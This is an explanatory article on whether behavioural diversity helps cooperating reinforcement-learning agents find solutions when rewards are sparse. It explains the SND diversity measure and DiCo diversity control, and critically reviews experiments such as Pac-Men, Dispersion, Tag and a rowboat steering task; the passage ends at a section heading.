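# Does behavioural diversity help cooperating agents find solutions when rewards are rare?

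## What does the claim say, and what does it not say?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners, called agents, act in the same world at the same time, and the team receives a single reward. Researchers use it to study problems such as robot swarms, traffic management and simulated football.

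Agents on a cooperating team can all run one learned behaviour or each learn their own. Designers usually choose one shared behaviour because it needs less data. However, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) reported in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that when rewards are rare, agents find cooperative solutions more effectively if they behave differently from one another.

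### Four robots at a crossing

In one experiment, for example, four identical robots start at a crossing where four corridors meet, with food at the end of each corridor. The south corridor is the shortest, the east and west corridors are twice as long, and the north corridor is three times as long. Each robot sees only which cells contain food in the three-by-three patch around it, and does not know where it is. The whole team earns 1 whenever any robot eats a piece of food, and each piece can be eaten only once. After 300 steps the episode ends and the robots start over.

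A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to a probability distribution over its actions. The robot draws its next action from that distribution. Early in training the distribution is broad, so the robot wanders. This wandering makes up most of the team's exploration, which means trying actions whose value is not yet known.

The reward here is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step and arrives only when something rare happens. A designer could make it dense by rewarding the robots for every step towards food. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (2022) instead made a dense reward sparse. It took a navigation task that normally rewards a team for being near a set of landmarks, and changed it to give a reward only when every agent was close to its assigned landmark at the same moment.

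Sparse rewards stall learning, and a little arithmetic shows why. In a common family of methods each agent keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come. After each step it computes an error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*h*′) − *V*(*h*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *h* and *h*′ are the agent's history before and after the step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A positive δ makes the action more likely and a negative δ makes it less likely. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the full procedure. Now suppose the team has never met any food. Then *r* has always been 0, *V* settles near 0, δ comes out near 0 too, and the reward gives the policy no direction in which to improve. Amato puts the problem as a question: "If agents never experience good behavior, how can they learn about it?"

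### Why several agents can make it worse

If each robot can move in four directions or stand still, it has 5 options per step. Four robots together have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, and ten have almost ten million. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this exponential growth a central problem of the field. The number of joint policies grows much faster than the number of joint actions. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, Amato calculates that the number of joint policies over ten steps has more than 23 million digits.

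A reward is rare when only a small share of the space earns it, so a big space alone does not make a reward rare. Suppose each of the four robots picks one of the four corridors at random and walks to its end. There are then 4⁴ = 256 equally likely outcomes. If there is food only in the north and any one robot can eat it, 175 of the 256 outcomes earn a reward, or 68%. A lone robot would have a 25% chance, so the extra robots help in this case.

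If the food is in a crate that takes all four robots to open, only 1 outcome in 256 earns a reward. Exactly three of the robots reach the crate in another 12 outcomes, but these near misses earn the same as total failure. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) call such tasks tightly coupled in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*. In these tasks, agents get a reward only when some minimum number of them coordinate, and partial coordination brings no feedback.

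Teams also waste effort. Aydeniz and colleagues point out that agents who explore without knowing what their teammates are trying tend to cover the same ground. Four robots that all spend the morning in the south corridor learn little more about the building than one robot would. This is why the idea that differences might help is intuitive. But the intuition has limits, because four robots that spread out will never open the crate.

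### One network or four

Most cooperative teams use parameter sharing, in which all the agents run one network and every agent's experience updates it. In the corridor, a 300-step episode then gives a single policy 1,200 steps of practice, instead of giving four policies 300 steps each. This improves sample efficiency, the amount learned from each step of experience. Sharing also leaves far fewer parameters to train.

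At the crossing, all four robots see the same empty patch of floor, so a shared network gives them the same distribution over moves. They are a homogeneous team, which means that its agents would all choose from the same action distribution if given the same observation. Homogeneous robots can still move in different directions by chance, since each draws its own move, and once they see different things they may act differently. The drawback is that no particular robot can be assigned to go north.

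In a heterogeneous team, agents given the same observation can draw their actions from different distributions. Behavioural diversity is how much those distributions differ. The simplest way to allow it is to give each agent its own network, but a team of four must then learn four policies, each from a smaller share of the data.

A popular compromise is to keep one shared network and add a label, called an agent index, to each robot's observation. The network can then learn to send robot 1 north and robot 2 south. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) object that a single network has to switch between several behaviours based on one number, which can make the policy change abruptly. They also cite earlier work in which performance fell as the number of behaviours to learn increased, for reasons other than network size.

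The index also makes the word "homogeneous" ambiguous. If the index counts as part of the observation, a team that shares a network is homogeneous by definition, but an observer who sees only the corridor would call the same team heterogeneous. The 2024 study uses "homogeneous" for shared networks both with and without an index, so a comparison with "homogeneous agents" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers trained.

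### The claim and its origin

Bettini and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2024 study that "diverse agents are more effective at finding cooperative solutions in sparse reward settings". They made this point because the field commonly favours homogeneous strategies, "mainly due to computational considerations". Researchers share parameters between agents to save computation, and they seldom ask how this hinders the agents' search for solutions.

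Li and colleagues had already raised this suspicion in 2021, writing that agents with shared parameters tend to act alike when they observe similar things, "preventing efficient exploration". They also created the corridor task, which they called Pac-Men and the Cambridge group later adapted. But they cautioned that agents that share no parameters have a much larger parameter space to search, and that much of this search may be wasted because the agents do not need to differ all the time.

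The researchers discussed here all agree that separate policies learn less from the same amount of experience. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) treat this loss as a given and say that a core practical question is when the benefits of diversity outweigh it. The 2024 claim is in effect that, when rewards are rare, better search more than makes up for the lost data. The Cambridge group supports this with the corridor experiment, in which teams held to high diversity earned more and converged faster.

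The claim is that behavioural diversity helps on some tasks, and nobody in this literature argues that more diversity is always better. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) reports that on tasks that suit uniform behaviour, agents left free to differ became too diverse and learned less efficiently. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts diversity during training. In tests on six configurations of two cooperative tasks, the controller kept diversity low where homogeneous policies were an advantage and raised it where the task required agents to behave differently.

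### Three readings of "more effective"

"More effective at finding" has no unit attached. Picture the usual training curve, with the team's average reward on the vertical axis and the number of steps of experience on the horizontal axis. The claim could mean any of these:

1. Diverse teams reach a higher final reward. Their curve ends higher up.
2. Diverse teams reach a given reward in fewer steps. Their curve crosses some fixed height earlier.
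3. Diverse teams reach their first success sooner. They need less experience before the rare event happens to them at all.

Only speed and first success measure discovery. Final reward depends on what a team can do after it has finished learning, and it may be lower because the team never found the solution or because its policy could not have carried out the solution even if found.

Two experiments in the 2023 paper by Bettini and colleagues show how different final reward and speed can be as measures. In one, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, had to cross a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The robots could not observe their own sizes. With separate policies, the big robot learned to take the large gap and the small robot the small one. With a shared policy, the pair never got through, however long they trained. This difference in final reward has little to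 do with rare rewards, because the designers rewarded the robots for lining up with the passage on the way.

In the other experiment, two identical robots met head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, so one had to back into a recess to let the other by. Both kinds of team solved the task and reached equal final reward. The heterogeneous team needed about 20 training rounds of 200 episodes each, or roughly 4,000 episodes, while the homogeneous team needed about 300 rounds, or roughly 60,000 episodes. Neither experiment recorded when a team first succeeded.

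Time to first success should be considered separately from the total time a team takes to reach a given reward, which also includes the time it needs to learn to repeat that success reliably. Diversity might shorten the search, while parameter sharing might speed up the later learning because all four robots learn from the one that found the food. A diverse team could therefore find the north food first but reach a good average reward later than a team that shares parameters. Someone looking only at the training curve would then conclude that diversity had not helped the search. They could just as easily conclude that it had helped when it had not. In the corridor, the nearest food is easy to find, so first success is better defined as the first time a robot reaches the far end of the north corridor, or the first episode in which the team collects everything.

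The Cambridge group's own papers move between these readings. In the paper on controlling diversity, Bettini and colleagues claim "higher performance, exploration, and sample efficiency" in a single phrase. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, make a claim about speed: controlling diversity can help the exploration phase along and so find the best policies faster. Amir and colleagues deal in final reward. They define the heterogeneity gain as

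Δ*R* = *R*_het − *R*_hom,

the best reward a heterogeneous team can reach minus the best reward a homogeneous team can reach. This compares the best possible teams and leaves out how long anyone took to find them. A task can have a gain of zero and still be one that diverse agents crack sooner, as the two robots in the narrow corridor suggest. It can also have a large gain and be no easier to search.

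In their 2024 study, Bettini and colleagues treat reward in the corridor task as proportional to exploration success, so they take a team that earns more to have explored better. That holds only if every team could have collected all the food had it known where to look. This is doubtful for robots that share one policy and see the same blank floor, so a higher reward may also reflect a better ability to collect food once its location is known.

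### Other things people call diversity

The claim concerns behavioural differences among teammates who act together. Some researchers keep a population of alternative policies and select for variety as well as performance, and some use that kind of variety to prepare agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Bettini and colleagues distinguish both from diversity within a team. The claim is also not about physical differences, such as size, speed or sensors, which Bettini and colleagues separate from behavioural ones in their 2023 paper. They give the example of two identical drones watching over one site, where one surveys from far away and directs the other to whatever needs a closer look. The four robots at the crossing likewise have the same hardware and the same reward, and only their policies can differ.

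## How is behavioural diversity measured and controlled?

To test whether differences between agents help a search, researchers need to measure and control how differently the agents in a team behave. The Cambridge group measures this with System Neural Diversity (SND) and sets it with Diversity Control (DiCo).

### From two agents to a team

SND is designed for agents with continuous actions, such as pushing with a certain force and direction. For each observation, an agent's network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the action, and the agent draws its action from the Gaussian (bell curve) with those values. The mean is what the agent tends to do, and the standard deviation is how much its actions vary around that.

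The calculation starts with two agents and one observation. Both networks receive the same observation, and the 2-Wasserstein distance compares the two bell curves that come out. If each curve were a heap of sand, the distance would reflect the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other. For Gaussians whose action dimensions vary independently, it is

*W*₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²).

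Suppose one robot tends to push east, with mean (1, 0), and another tends to push north, with mean (0, 1). If their standard deviations match, the distance between their behaviours is √2, or about 1.41. Two robots with the same mean also have a distance above zero if one acts more randomly than the other.

The next step is to average this distance over many observations, which gives a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between agents *i* and *j*. Bettini and colleagues collect the observations by running the team and recording what every agent sees. They avoid invented observations because a network may do anything at all on inputs it never met in training. Finally, SND is the average over all pairs in a team of *n* agents:

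SND = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*), with each pair counted once.

An SND of 0 means all the agents have the same policy on those observations. SND is in the units of the action, so a value of 0.5 may be large in one task and very small in another.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a more familiar way to compare distributions. Bettini and colleagues rejected it partly because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to B via C is never shorter than going directly, and partly because it can become very large when agents act with little randomness. For two Gaussians with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²). That is 0.5 when σ is 1, 50 when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 in all three cases. Policies often become less random during training, so a team's diversity as measured by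 KL could rise sharply while the agents' average actions stayed the same.

### What happens when the team grows

If three agents are all at behavioural distance *x* from one another and a fourth joins at the same distance from each, SND remains *x*. Bettini and colleagues checked this on a navigation task in which every agent had its own goal. SND was 1.51 with two agents and 1.43 with eight, while Hierarchic Social Entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.51 to 5.21.

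SND falls, however, when agents duplicate one another. With two goals and half the team assigned to each, it fell from 1.49 for two agents to 0.98 for four and 0.81 for eight. This is reasonable for a measure of redundancy but awkward for studying exploration, because adding a second robot to every corridor lowers SND even though the team still covers the same ground.

A rowboat shows how to work out the value that a task calls for. Two agents sit on each side of the boat, and each applies a force between −1 and 1. The same force turns the boat one way from the left and the other way from the right. The agents know the boat's heading and the heading they want, but not which side they are on. For the fastest turn, one side pushes at 1 and the other at −1, so agents on opposite sides are at distance 2 and agents on the same side are at distance 0. Four agents make six pairs, of which four are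 across the boat and two are on the same side:

SND = (4 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 8/6 ≈ 1.33.

With eight rowers, the ideal value drops to 8/7, or about 1.14, although each side still does the same job. Few tasks are simple enough to calculate the ideal value in advance.

The average also doesn't show which agents differ from each other. The SND is 1 if one rower is at distance 2 from three identical teammates, but also if two pairs of identical rowers are at distance 1.5 from each other. The full table of pairwise distances, which Bettini and colleagues report for several of their experiments, distinguishes these cases.

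Comparing every pair takes much more computation in big teams, since four agents make 6 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) averages over a chosen subset of pairs instead. In a training run with 100 agents, a random tenth of the pairs tracked the full SND closely with about a tenth of the computation. The possible error depends on the number of pairs sampled, not on the size of the team. For a random sample of 495 pairs, Ray's bound gives at least a 95% chance that the estimate differs from the true value by no more than about 6% of the largest possible distance between two agents. A fixed choice of pairs is riskier because, Ray warns, it can hide diversity. In the rowboat example, comparing each agent only with its neighbour on the same side would give a diversity of 0.

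### Why measuring is not enough

If teams with separate policies finish training with a high SND and a high reward, their diversity may have helped them find the reward, or they may equally have found the reward first and divided up the work afterwards.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, see diversity as a result in this way. They list five ways in which two agents can differ:

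- **Observation:** they perceive the same situation differently.
- **Response transition:** the world affects them differently, for instance because one has a lower top speed.
- **Effect transition:** they affect the world differently, as when one attracts nearby objects and the other repels them.
- **Objective:** they receive different rewards.
- **Policy:** they choose differently when they observe the same thing.

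To measure any of these, Hu and colleagues define a heterogeneity distance,

*d* = ∫ *D*[*F*ᵢ(·|*x*), *F*ⱼ(·|*x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *F* is the function being compared, *x* is its input, *p*(*x*) is how often that input occurs, and *D* is a distance between distributions. If *F* is the policy and *D* is the Wasserstein distance, the formula is essentially the *d*(*i*, *j*) used in SND. In practice, Hu and colleagues train a network to encode each agent's function in a standard form and then compare the encodings.

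Hu and colleagues argue that differences in policy ultimately come from the agents' circumstances, which force them to divide the labour. This view has difficulty explaining the four robots at the crossing, which match on the first four counts and can still gain by going separate ways. But Hu and colleagues report something similar in their tests on the video game StarCraft, where even units of the same type drifted into different roles as they interacted with the world. If diversity usually arises like this, a correlation between SND and reward is weak evidence that diversity speeds up search. Testing whether it does requires experiments that set the level of diversity and measure the effect.

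### How DiCo sets the diversity

DiCo builds each agent's policy from a shared part π_h and an individual deviation π_h,i, and rescales the deviations:

π_i(*o*) = π_h(*o*) + (SND_des / SND_now) × π_h,i(*o*).

SND_des is the target diversity, and SND_now is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. The sum applies to the means and standard deviations, and each agent draws its action afterwards.

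Suppose two robots on a line have equal standard deviations. For some observation, the shared network outputs a mean of 0.2, and the individual networks add 0.1 for robot 1 and −0.3 for robot 2, a difference of 0.4. If the target distance is 0.8, the scaling factor is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so robot 1 gets a mean of 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 and robot 2 gets 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.4. These means are 0.8 apart. The shared 0.2 shifts both means equally, so it doesn't affect the distance.

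With more than one observation, the target applies to the average difference across observations. If the robots' deviations are 0.4 apart on half of the observations and identical on the other half, SND_now is 0.2 and the factor is 4. The robots then end up 1.6 apart on the first half and still identical on the second. Training can therefore concentrate the differences on the observations where they increase reward. In a two-goal navigation task, Bettini and colleagues found that agents differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to travel in opposite directions.

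DiCo re-estimates SND_now from each training batch and smooths it with a running average, so the team's actual diversity can differ slightly from the target. A target of 0 removes the agents' individual deviations and leaves an ordinary shared network.

The hard part is choosing the target, which Patel's controller adjusts up and down during training by following the reward. With three agents, it settled at an SND of about 1.2 to 1.3 for three goals and about 0.8 for two. A drop of roughly this size is expected because SND averages over pairs of agents. If two of the three agents act alike, only two of the three pairs differ, and two-thirds of 1.25 is 0.83.

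Another option is to set only a minimum, as Bettini and colleagues did in the corridor experiment. With a minimum of 2, DiCo multiplies the deviations of a team with an SND of 1.5 by 1.33 and leaves a team with an SND of 2.6 unchanged. The label "SND ≥ 2" therefore gives only the minimum, and two teams with different minimums may turn out equally diverse. Graphs should use the measured SND on the axis.

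### Why it matters that the reward stays the same

Many earlier methods give agents an intrinsic reward, an extra reward added by the designer, for differing from their teammates. This makes the agents behave differently from one another, and it also gives them a learning signal at steps where the task itself provides no reward. If such a team learns faster, either effect could be the reason.

DiCo adds no diversity bonus, so a team that has never found food still learns nothing from the reward. If the team nevertheless finds the food sooner, the cause must be the policies that DiCo imposed. This makes DiCo a much better tool than a diversity bonus for testing whether behavioural diversity helps agents find solutions when rewards are rare.

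For deterministic policies with limited actions, though, Bettini and colleagues add a small penalty for means outside the allowed range. Without it, agents could meet the diversity target with differences that don't affect their actions. For example, if the maximum push is 1, two robots with means of 1 and 3 both push at 1, even though their means are 2 apart.

A bigger concern is that DiCo changes each agent as well as the team. A robot whose actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 moves back and forth around the same spot. If DiCo separates two such robots by moving their means to 1 and −1, they differ more, but each also moves more consistently in one direction. That alone might help it reach the end of a long corridor.

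### What SND leaves out

SND compares what agents would do if they saw the same thing, but exploration depends on where they go. Four robots that share one policy have an SND of 0 even if they wander into four different corridors by chance. Conversely, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that large differences in action need not produce different movements. Two robots that press against the same wall with different force have a positive SND, though neither moves. Other measures compare the states and actions that occur along agents' actual paths. For the corridor, counting the distinct cells the team visited would be enough.

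SND also attaches each policy to a particular agent. Büchi and colleagues show that it can therefore be 0 for two agents that swap policies midway, even though they differ at every moment. Their alternative, Neural Manifold Diversity, measures the distance between the behaviours in use, regardless of which agent is using them. It still compares actions, so the problem with the wall applies to it too.

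A high SND also doesn't mean that the differences are useful. Two robots that circle the crossing in opposite directions are diverse but earn no reward. *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that behavioural diversity does not establish distinct functional roles, and recommends a profile of several measures over a single score. In an experiment by Bettini and colleagues, two robots moving into a headwind learned that one could shelter the other. When the wind stopped, they kept the formation and much of their diversity, but earned no more reward than a team with a shared policy. The difference helped again only when the wind returned.

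### Shared networks that act differently

An agent index makes both SND and the word "homogeneous" ambiguous. Suppose the network sends robot 1 east with a mean action of 1 and robot 2 west with a mean action of −1. When both robots see the same patch of floor, the distance between them is 2 if each keeps its own index, but 0 if both must receive the same index. Bettini and colleagues (2024) give indexed teams a diversity target of 0, so a team could send one robot down each corridor and still count as having no diversity.

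Richer observations can have the same effect without any label. In another task from the SND paper by Bettini and colleagues, two identical robots carried a bar with an off-centre weight through a gap. A shared network could work out from the robots' motion which one had the heavy end, and it earned the maximum reward, as did separate policies. The separate policies had a clearly positive SND, while a shared policy has an SND of 0 by definition. The separate policies were also more robust to noise in the observations, which makes it harder for a shared network to tell the robots apart.

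## What did the experiments behind the claim find?

The claim about rare rewards rests mainly on Pac-Men, the experiment with four robots at a crossing. The group's papers on SND and DiCo include several other tasks. Diversity helped in some and slowed learning or lowered the reward in others.

### The corridor experiment

In Pac-Men, robots that see only the nine cells around them have 300 steps to collect the food at the ends of four unequal corridors. They move by applying a two-dimensional force to themselves, and they pass through one another, so no robot can block a corridor. They don't communicate. Their networks have no memory, so a robot can't take into account how long it has been walking or where it has already looked. At almost every step it sees nine empty cells, so its network produces the same action distribution each time.

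The group trained every team with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). In this method each agent estimates future reward from its own observations alone, and each update changes the policy only a little. The group ran six seeds, meaning six independent training runs, for each of these:

- a team with one shared policy
- a team with one shared policy and an agent index
- teams that DiCo kept above a minimum SND, at several different minimums

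The teams with high diversity did best on both final reward and speed. Only they collected all the food, while less diverse teams missed the food at the end of the north corridor. Teams with a minimum SND of 2 also improved quickly from the start of training. The team with an agent index earned less and learned more slowly than the teams with enforced diversity.

The group does not report when a team first reached the north food, so its only evidence on speed is the slope of the reward curve.

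### Why the plain shared policy had no chance

A shared policy without an index can't do this task well, however long it trains. If its mean push is south when a robot sees an empty patch, all four robots drift south and eat the nearest food. Then they see an empty patch again and keep pushing against the end wall.

Rewards from different corridors also pull this policy in opposite directions. If one robot eats in the north and another in the south, learning reinforces both northward and southward pushes on the same empty patch. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so the policy can't favour both, and its mean ends up somewhere in between. Similarly, when Bettini and colleagues made two robots with different goals share a policy, both settled at the midpoint between the goals.

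A shared policy could keep its pushes very random so that the robots wander into different corridors by chance, but they would cover distance slowly. Ignoring walls and momentum, a robot that takes 300 steps in random directions typically ends up about 17 steps from where it started, compared with 300 for a robot that always goes the same way.

The gap between diverse teams and the team with a plain shared policy mostly shows that the task needs different behaviours. It is weak evidence about whether diversity helps agents search, because even the best policy the shared-policy team could represent would depend on luck to get most of the food.

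Measuring success by reward makes this worse. Each piece of food counts only once, so the team's reward is in effect the number of corridor ends the robots reached between them. The experiment forces the robots to push in different directions and then scores them on how widely they spread. A positive result was therefore to be expected, though it does confirm that DiCo changes where the robots go.

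### What the agent index controls for

The comparison with the indexed team resolves part of the objection. That team could have sent one robot down each corridor but didn't learn to do so well enough, so the diverse teams' lead over it can't come only from the task's need for different behaviours.

The control does not show why it didn't. The robots may have started out too alike and rarely visited the far corridors, which would support the claim. The cause may instead have been abrupt switching between behaviours, which was the group's earlier objection to agent indices. The rowboat task supports this second explanation somewhat, because an indexed team also ended below the best reward there. Bettini and colleagues suggest this was probably because the network had to make a large jump between the two roles. If the same thing happened in Pac-Men, the problem was the form of the network and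 had little to do with exploration.

A team with separate policies and no minimum SND would help decide between these explanations, but the group describes no such team for Pac-Men. The teams with low minimums come close. DiCo set only a minimum, so these teams were free to become more diverse if that earned more, yet only the teams with high minimums found all the food. This is the experiment's best evidence that enforced diversity helps the search, since the less diverse teams could have represented the same solution.

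Even this comparison changes two things at once, because a minimum SND also forces the robots to push harder. The distance between two pushes can't be greater than their sizes added together. For example, two robots with mean pushes of size 0.5 can be at most 1 apart, which happens when they push in opposite directions. Averaging over all pairs gives, for robots that act equally randomly,

average size of the mean pushes ≥ SND / 2.

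The robots' mean pushes must have an average size of at least 1 when the minimum SND is 2, and at least 0.25 when it is 0.5. Robots heading down the four corridors need larger pushes. Pushes of size 1 in the four compass directions give an SND of only 1.61, so reaching 2 requires pushes of about 1.24.

A robot with a strong, constant push keeps to one course of action for many steps. This commitment would help even a lone robot, which has no teammates to differ from. It also spreads a team out a good deal without any pressure to differ. If four robots each pick a corridor at random and stick to it, they reach 2.7 of the four ends on average before learning anything. The Pac-Men results can't show how much of the benefit came from commitment and how much from the differences between the robots.

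### Tasks with an unconstrained team

The papers on DiCo and SND include a comparison that Pac-Men lacks. Besides teams with a set diversity, Bettini and colleagues trained unconstrained teams, whose agents had individual networks and could differ by whatever amount they learned to. An unconstrained team can represent every solution that a constrained team can. If the constrained team does better, the unconstrained team could have represented a better solution but did not find it, though it might with more training. This comparison is therefore a much better test of search than a comparison with a shared policy.

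The table lists the set-ups, including two tasks where diversity did harm.

| Task | Agents | Algorithm | Seeds | What earns reward | SND that did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men | 4 | IPPO | 6 | Eating food | Minimum of 2 |
| Dispersion | 4 | MADDPG | 4 | Eating food | 6 |
| Sampling | 3 | IDDPG | 3 | Entering a new cell | 5 |
| Tag | 2 chasers | IPPO | 5 | Each step in contact with the evader | 0.6 |
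| Differential Steering (rowboat) | 4 | MAPPO | 3 | Turning the boat to a set heading | 1.33 |
| Reverse Transport | 4 | IDDPG | 3 | Pushing a package towards a goal | 0 and 0.1 |
| Navigation to a common goal | 2 | IPPO | 4 | Moving closer to the goal | 0 |

MAPPO is a version of IPPO in which the estimate of future reward uses what all the agents observe. In MADDPG and IDDPG, each agent's policy picks one definite action, and the algorithm adds noise to it during training so that the agent tries other actions. MADDPG estimates future reward from all the agents' information, while IDDPG uses only one agent's.

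Only Pac-Men and Dispersion have truly sparse rewards. In Sampling, almost any move earns something at first, because nearly every cell is new. Tag is in between, because the chasers earn nothing until they catch the evader and then earn 1 for every step they stay in contact.

In the Dispersion task, four robots start together in the centre, with four pieces of food at random positions around them. Bettini and colleagues found that robots with a shared policy moved as a group from one piece to the next. The unconstrained team learned to split up and became more diverse as it trained, but by the end of training two robots still sometimes went for the same piece. The team with an SND of 6 learned faster and sent each robot to a different piece.

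This is the most direct support for the claim outside Pac-Men, because the reward is sparse and the unconstrained team could have represented the same solution. But every robot sees where all the food is and which pieces are gone, so the team has to discover a division of labour rather than a distant place, which is what the Pac-Men team has to find. Enforced diversity seems to have helped the robots divide the work sooner. That fits the phrase "finding cooperative solutions", but it is a narrower result than better exploration of an unknown space.

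In **Sampling**, three robots again start in the same place, and the team earns a reward whenever one of them enters a cell that nobody has visited. Robots with a shared policy stayed together and covered one area. The unconstrained robots set off in different directions, but later converged and went over some of the same cells. The team with an SND of 5 spread out at nearly equal angles and covered the most ground. As in Pac-Men, the reward measures spread, so we would expect a method that makes robots move differently to raise it.

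The robots' common starting point matters in both tasks. Bettini and colleagues explain that robots with a shared policy observe the same thing at the start, take the same action and reach the same next position, where this repeats. The noise added during training separates them only slightly. In Sampling, the robots observe their own positions, so a shared policy could treat them differently if they started further apart. The homogeneous team therefore failed in that task partly because of the starting positions and partly because it lacked diversity.

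In Tag, two chasers try to touch an evader among obstacles. They start at random positions and see where everyone is, so they can act differently even when they share a policy. But the chasers learned to run straight at the evader both when they shared a policy and when they were an unconstrained team. The unconstrained team had an SND of about 0.3. When Bettini and colleagues set the SND to 0.6, the chasers earned almost twice as much reward. One would follow the evader while the other went round an obstacle to cut it off, or the two would trap it in a corner.

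Bettini and colleagues also trained a DiCo team with an SND of 0.3, and it earned the same reward as the unconstrained team. This control suggests that the gain at 0.6 came from the higher diversity and not from some side effect of DiCo's scaling. Tag is therefore good evidence that enforced diversity can get a team out of a mediocre strategy. However, the evader learned alongside the chasers for the first 3 million steps before Bettini and colleagues froze its policy, so different teams may have faced evaders of different skill.

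In the rowboat experiment, Bettini and colleagues found that a team held to the ideal SND of 1.33 earned the most, while teams held to 0.5 or 2 did worse. The unconstrained team reached a similar solution with a similar SND but took longer, so the experiment gives clear evidence that holding the team to the ideal SND sped up learning.

The target of 1.33 already contained much of the solution, though. With forces limited to between −1 and 1, it is the highest SND that four rowers can have if their actions are equally random. They can reach it only if, at every heading, two rowers push fully forward and two push fully back. There are six ways to choose which two push forward. One turns the boat the right way, one turns it the wrong way, and in the other four the forces cancel out. DiCo had therefore reduced the problem to a choice among six patterns. The team with a target of 2 could meet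 it only if its rowers used forces beyond these limits or differed in how randomly they acted, so its poor result is to be expected.

The group's largest experiment, simulated football, adds little evidence about rare rewards. Teams earned a sparse reward for goals, but they also earned a dense reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and they trained against opponents that gradually became stronger. When two trained teams of five played each other 10,000 times, the team with an SND of 0.2 won 50.6% of the matches against the team with an SND of 0. Both teams had already reached the maximum reward of about 1 in training, so the matches tested how well they coped with an unfamiliar opponent rather than whether they could find a solution.

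### Where diversity did harm

Bettini's doctoral thesis, *Neural diversity in multi-agent learning* (2025), concludes that diversity is "fundamental for cooperation, exploration, and resilience", but the group's results support a more limited claim.

In Reverse Transport, four robots inside a heavy square package push it towards a goal. On the project's website, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok say they expected low diversity to suit this task because the robots benefit from doing the same thing. As expected, teams with an SND of 0 or 0.1 reached the best reward soonest. The unconstrained team became more diverse and learned more slowly, and a team with an SND of 1.2 did worse still.

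Bettini and colleagues trained two robots to navigate to a common goal at SND levels from 0 to 1. Again, both reward and stability fell as diversity rose. The robots tried to meet the diversity requirement far from the goal, where acting differently hurt their performance least. At an SND of 1 this no longer worked, and only one robot reached the goal while the other had to do something else. The unconstrained team learned the right behaviour, but more slowly and less steadily than the teams with an SND of 0 or 0.1.

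Too much diversity also did harm on a task that requires some diversity. When the two robots had different goals, higher diversity helped at first, but training became unstable at an SND of 1.5. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots could no longer act alike even where both needed to, so they never experienced what happens when they do. Diversity hindered exploration here because a minimum SND stops the team from trying, and so learning from, some joint behaviour.

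In the SND paper, Bettini and colleagues gave four robots a common goal and trained them with either a shared policy or separate ones. Both teams reached the same reward, and the shared policy needed much less training time. The researchers attribute this to sample efficiency, but they report training time in seconds. Running and updating four networks takes longer than running and updating one, even if both teams learn equally well from each step, so this result is weaker evidence about sample efficiency than it appears.

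None of these harmful cases had a rare reward. In Reverse Transport and the navigation tasks, the agents earned something for each bit of progress. The two truly sparse tasks, Pac-Men and Dispersion, both reward agents for going to different places. So the experiments can't show whether diversity helped because the rewards were rare or because the tasks rewarded splitting up. The group also didn't run Pac-Men with a dense reward, so there is no direct comparison of how much diversity helps when rewards are rare and when they are frequent.

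### Choosing the level and counting the runs

The SND levels that worked well range from 0 in the common-goal task to 6 in Dispersion. Part of this range comes from differences in the units of action, but the designer still has to choose a level for each task. Bettini and colleagues call this DiCo's main limitation, because the choice requires some knowledge of the task. They suggest training at several levels to see where performance breaks down, or training an unconstrained team first and measuring its SND.

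Either approach uses experience that the training curves leave out. Suppose a designer tries five levels, and the best one lets the team learn in half the steps an unconstrained team needs. The successful run looks twice as fast, but if each trial runs for that long, the five together take 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many steps as training the unconstrained team once. The objection is weaker when a designer can guess the level in advance, or set only a rough minimum, as in Pac-Men.

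The small number of seeds matters more for some tasks than for others. If two methods are equally good, the chance that all three runs of one beat all three runs of the other is 1 in 20. With four runs each it is 1 in 70, and with six it is 1 in 924. Luck would therefore be very unlikely to produce a clean separation between the Pac-Men teams. Sampling, the rowboat and Reverse Transport had only three seeds per team, and a lucky result becomes more likely when researchers compare several diversity levels and highlight the best one.

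## Does the task need diverse agents, or only the search for its solution?

Comparing how fast two teams find a solution makes sense only if both could carry it out. If no homogeneous team can, a heterogeneous team will win even if it explores badly. Pac-Men had this problem when the robots used a plain shared policy. In smaller games, the exact loss from using a shared policy is easy to calculate.

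### Games that a shared policy cannot win

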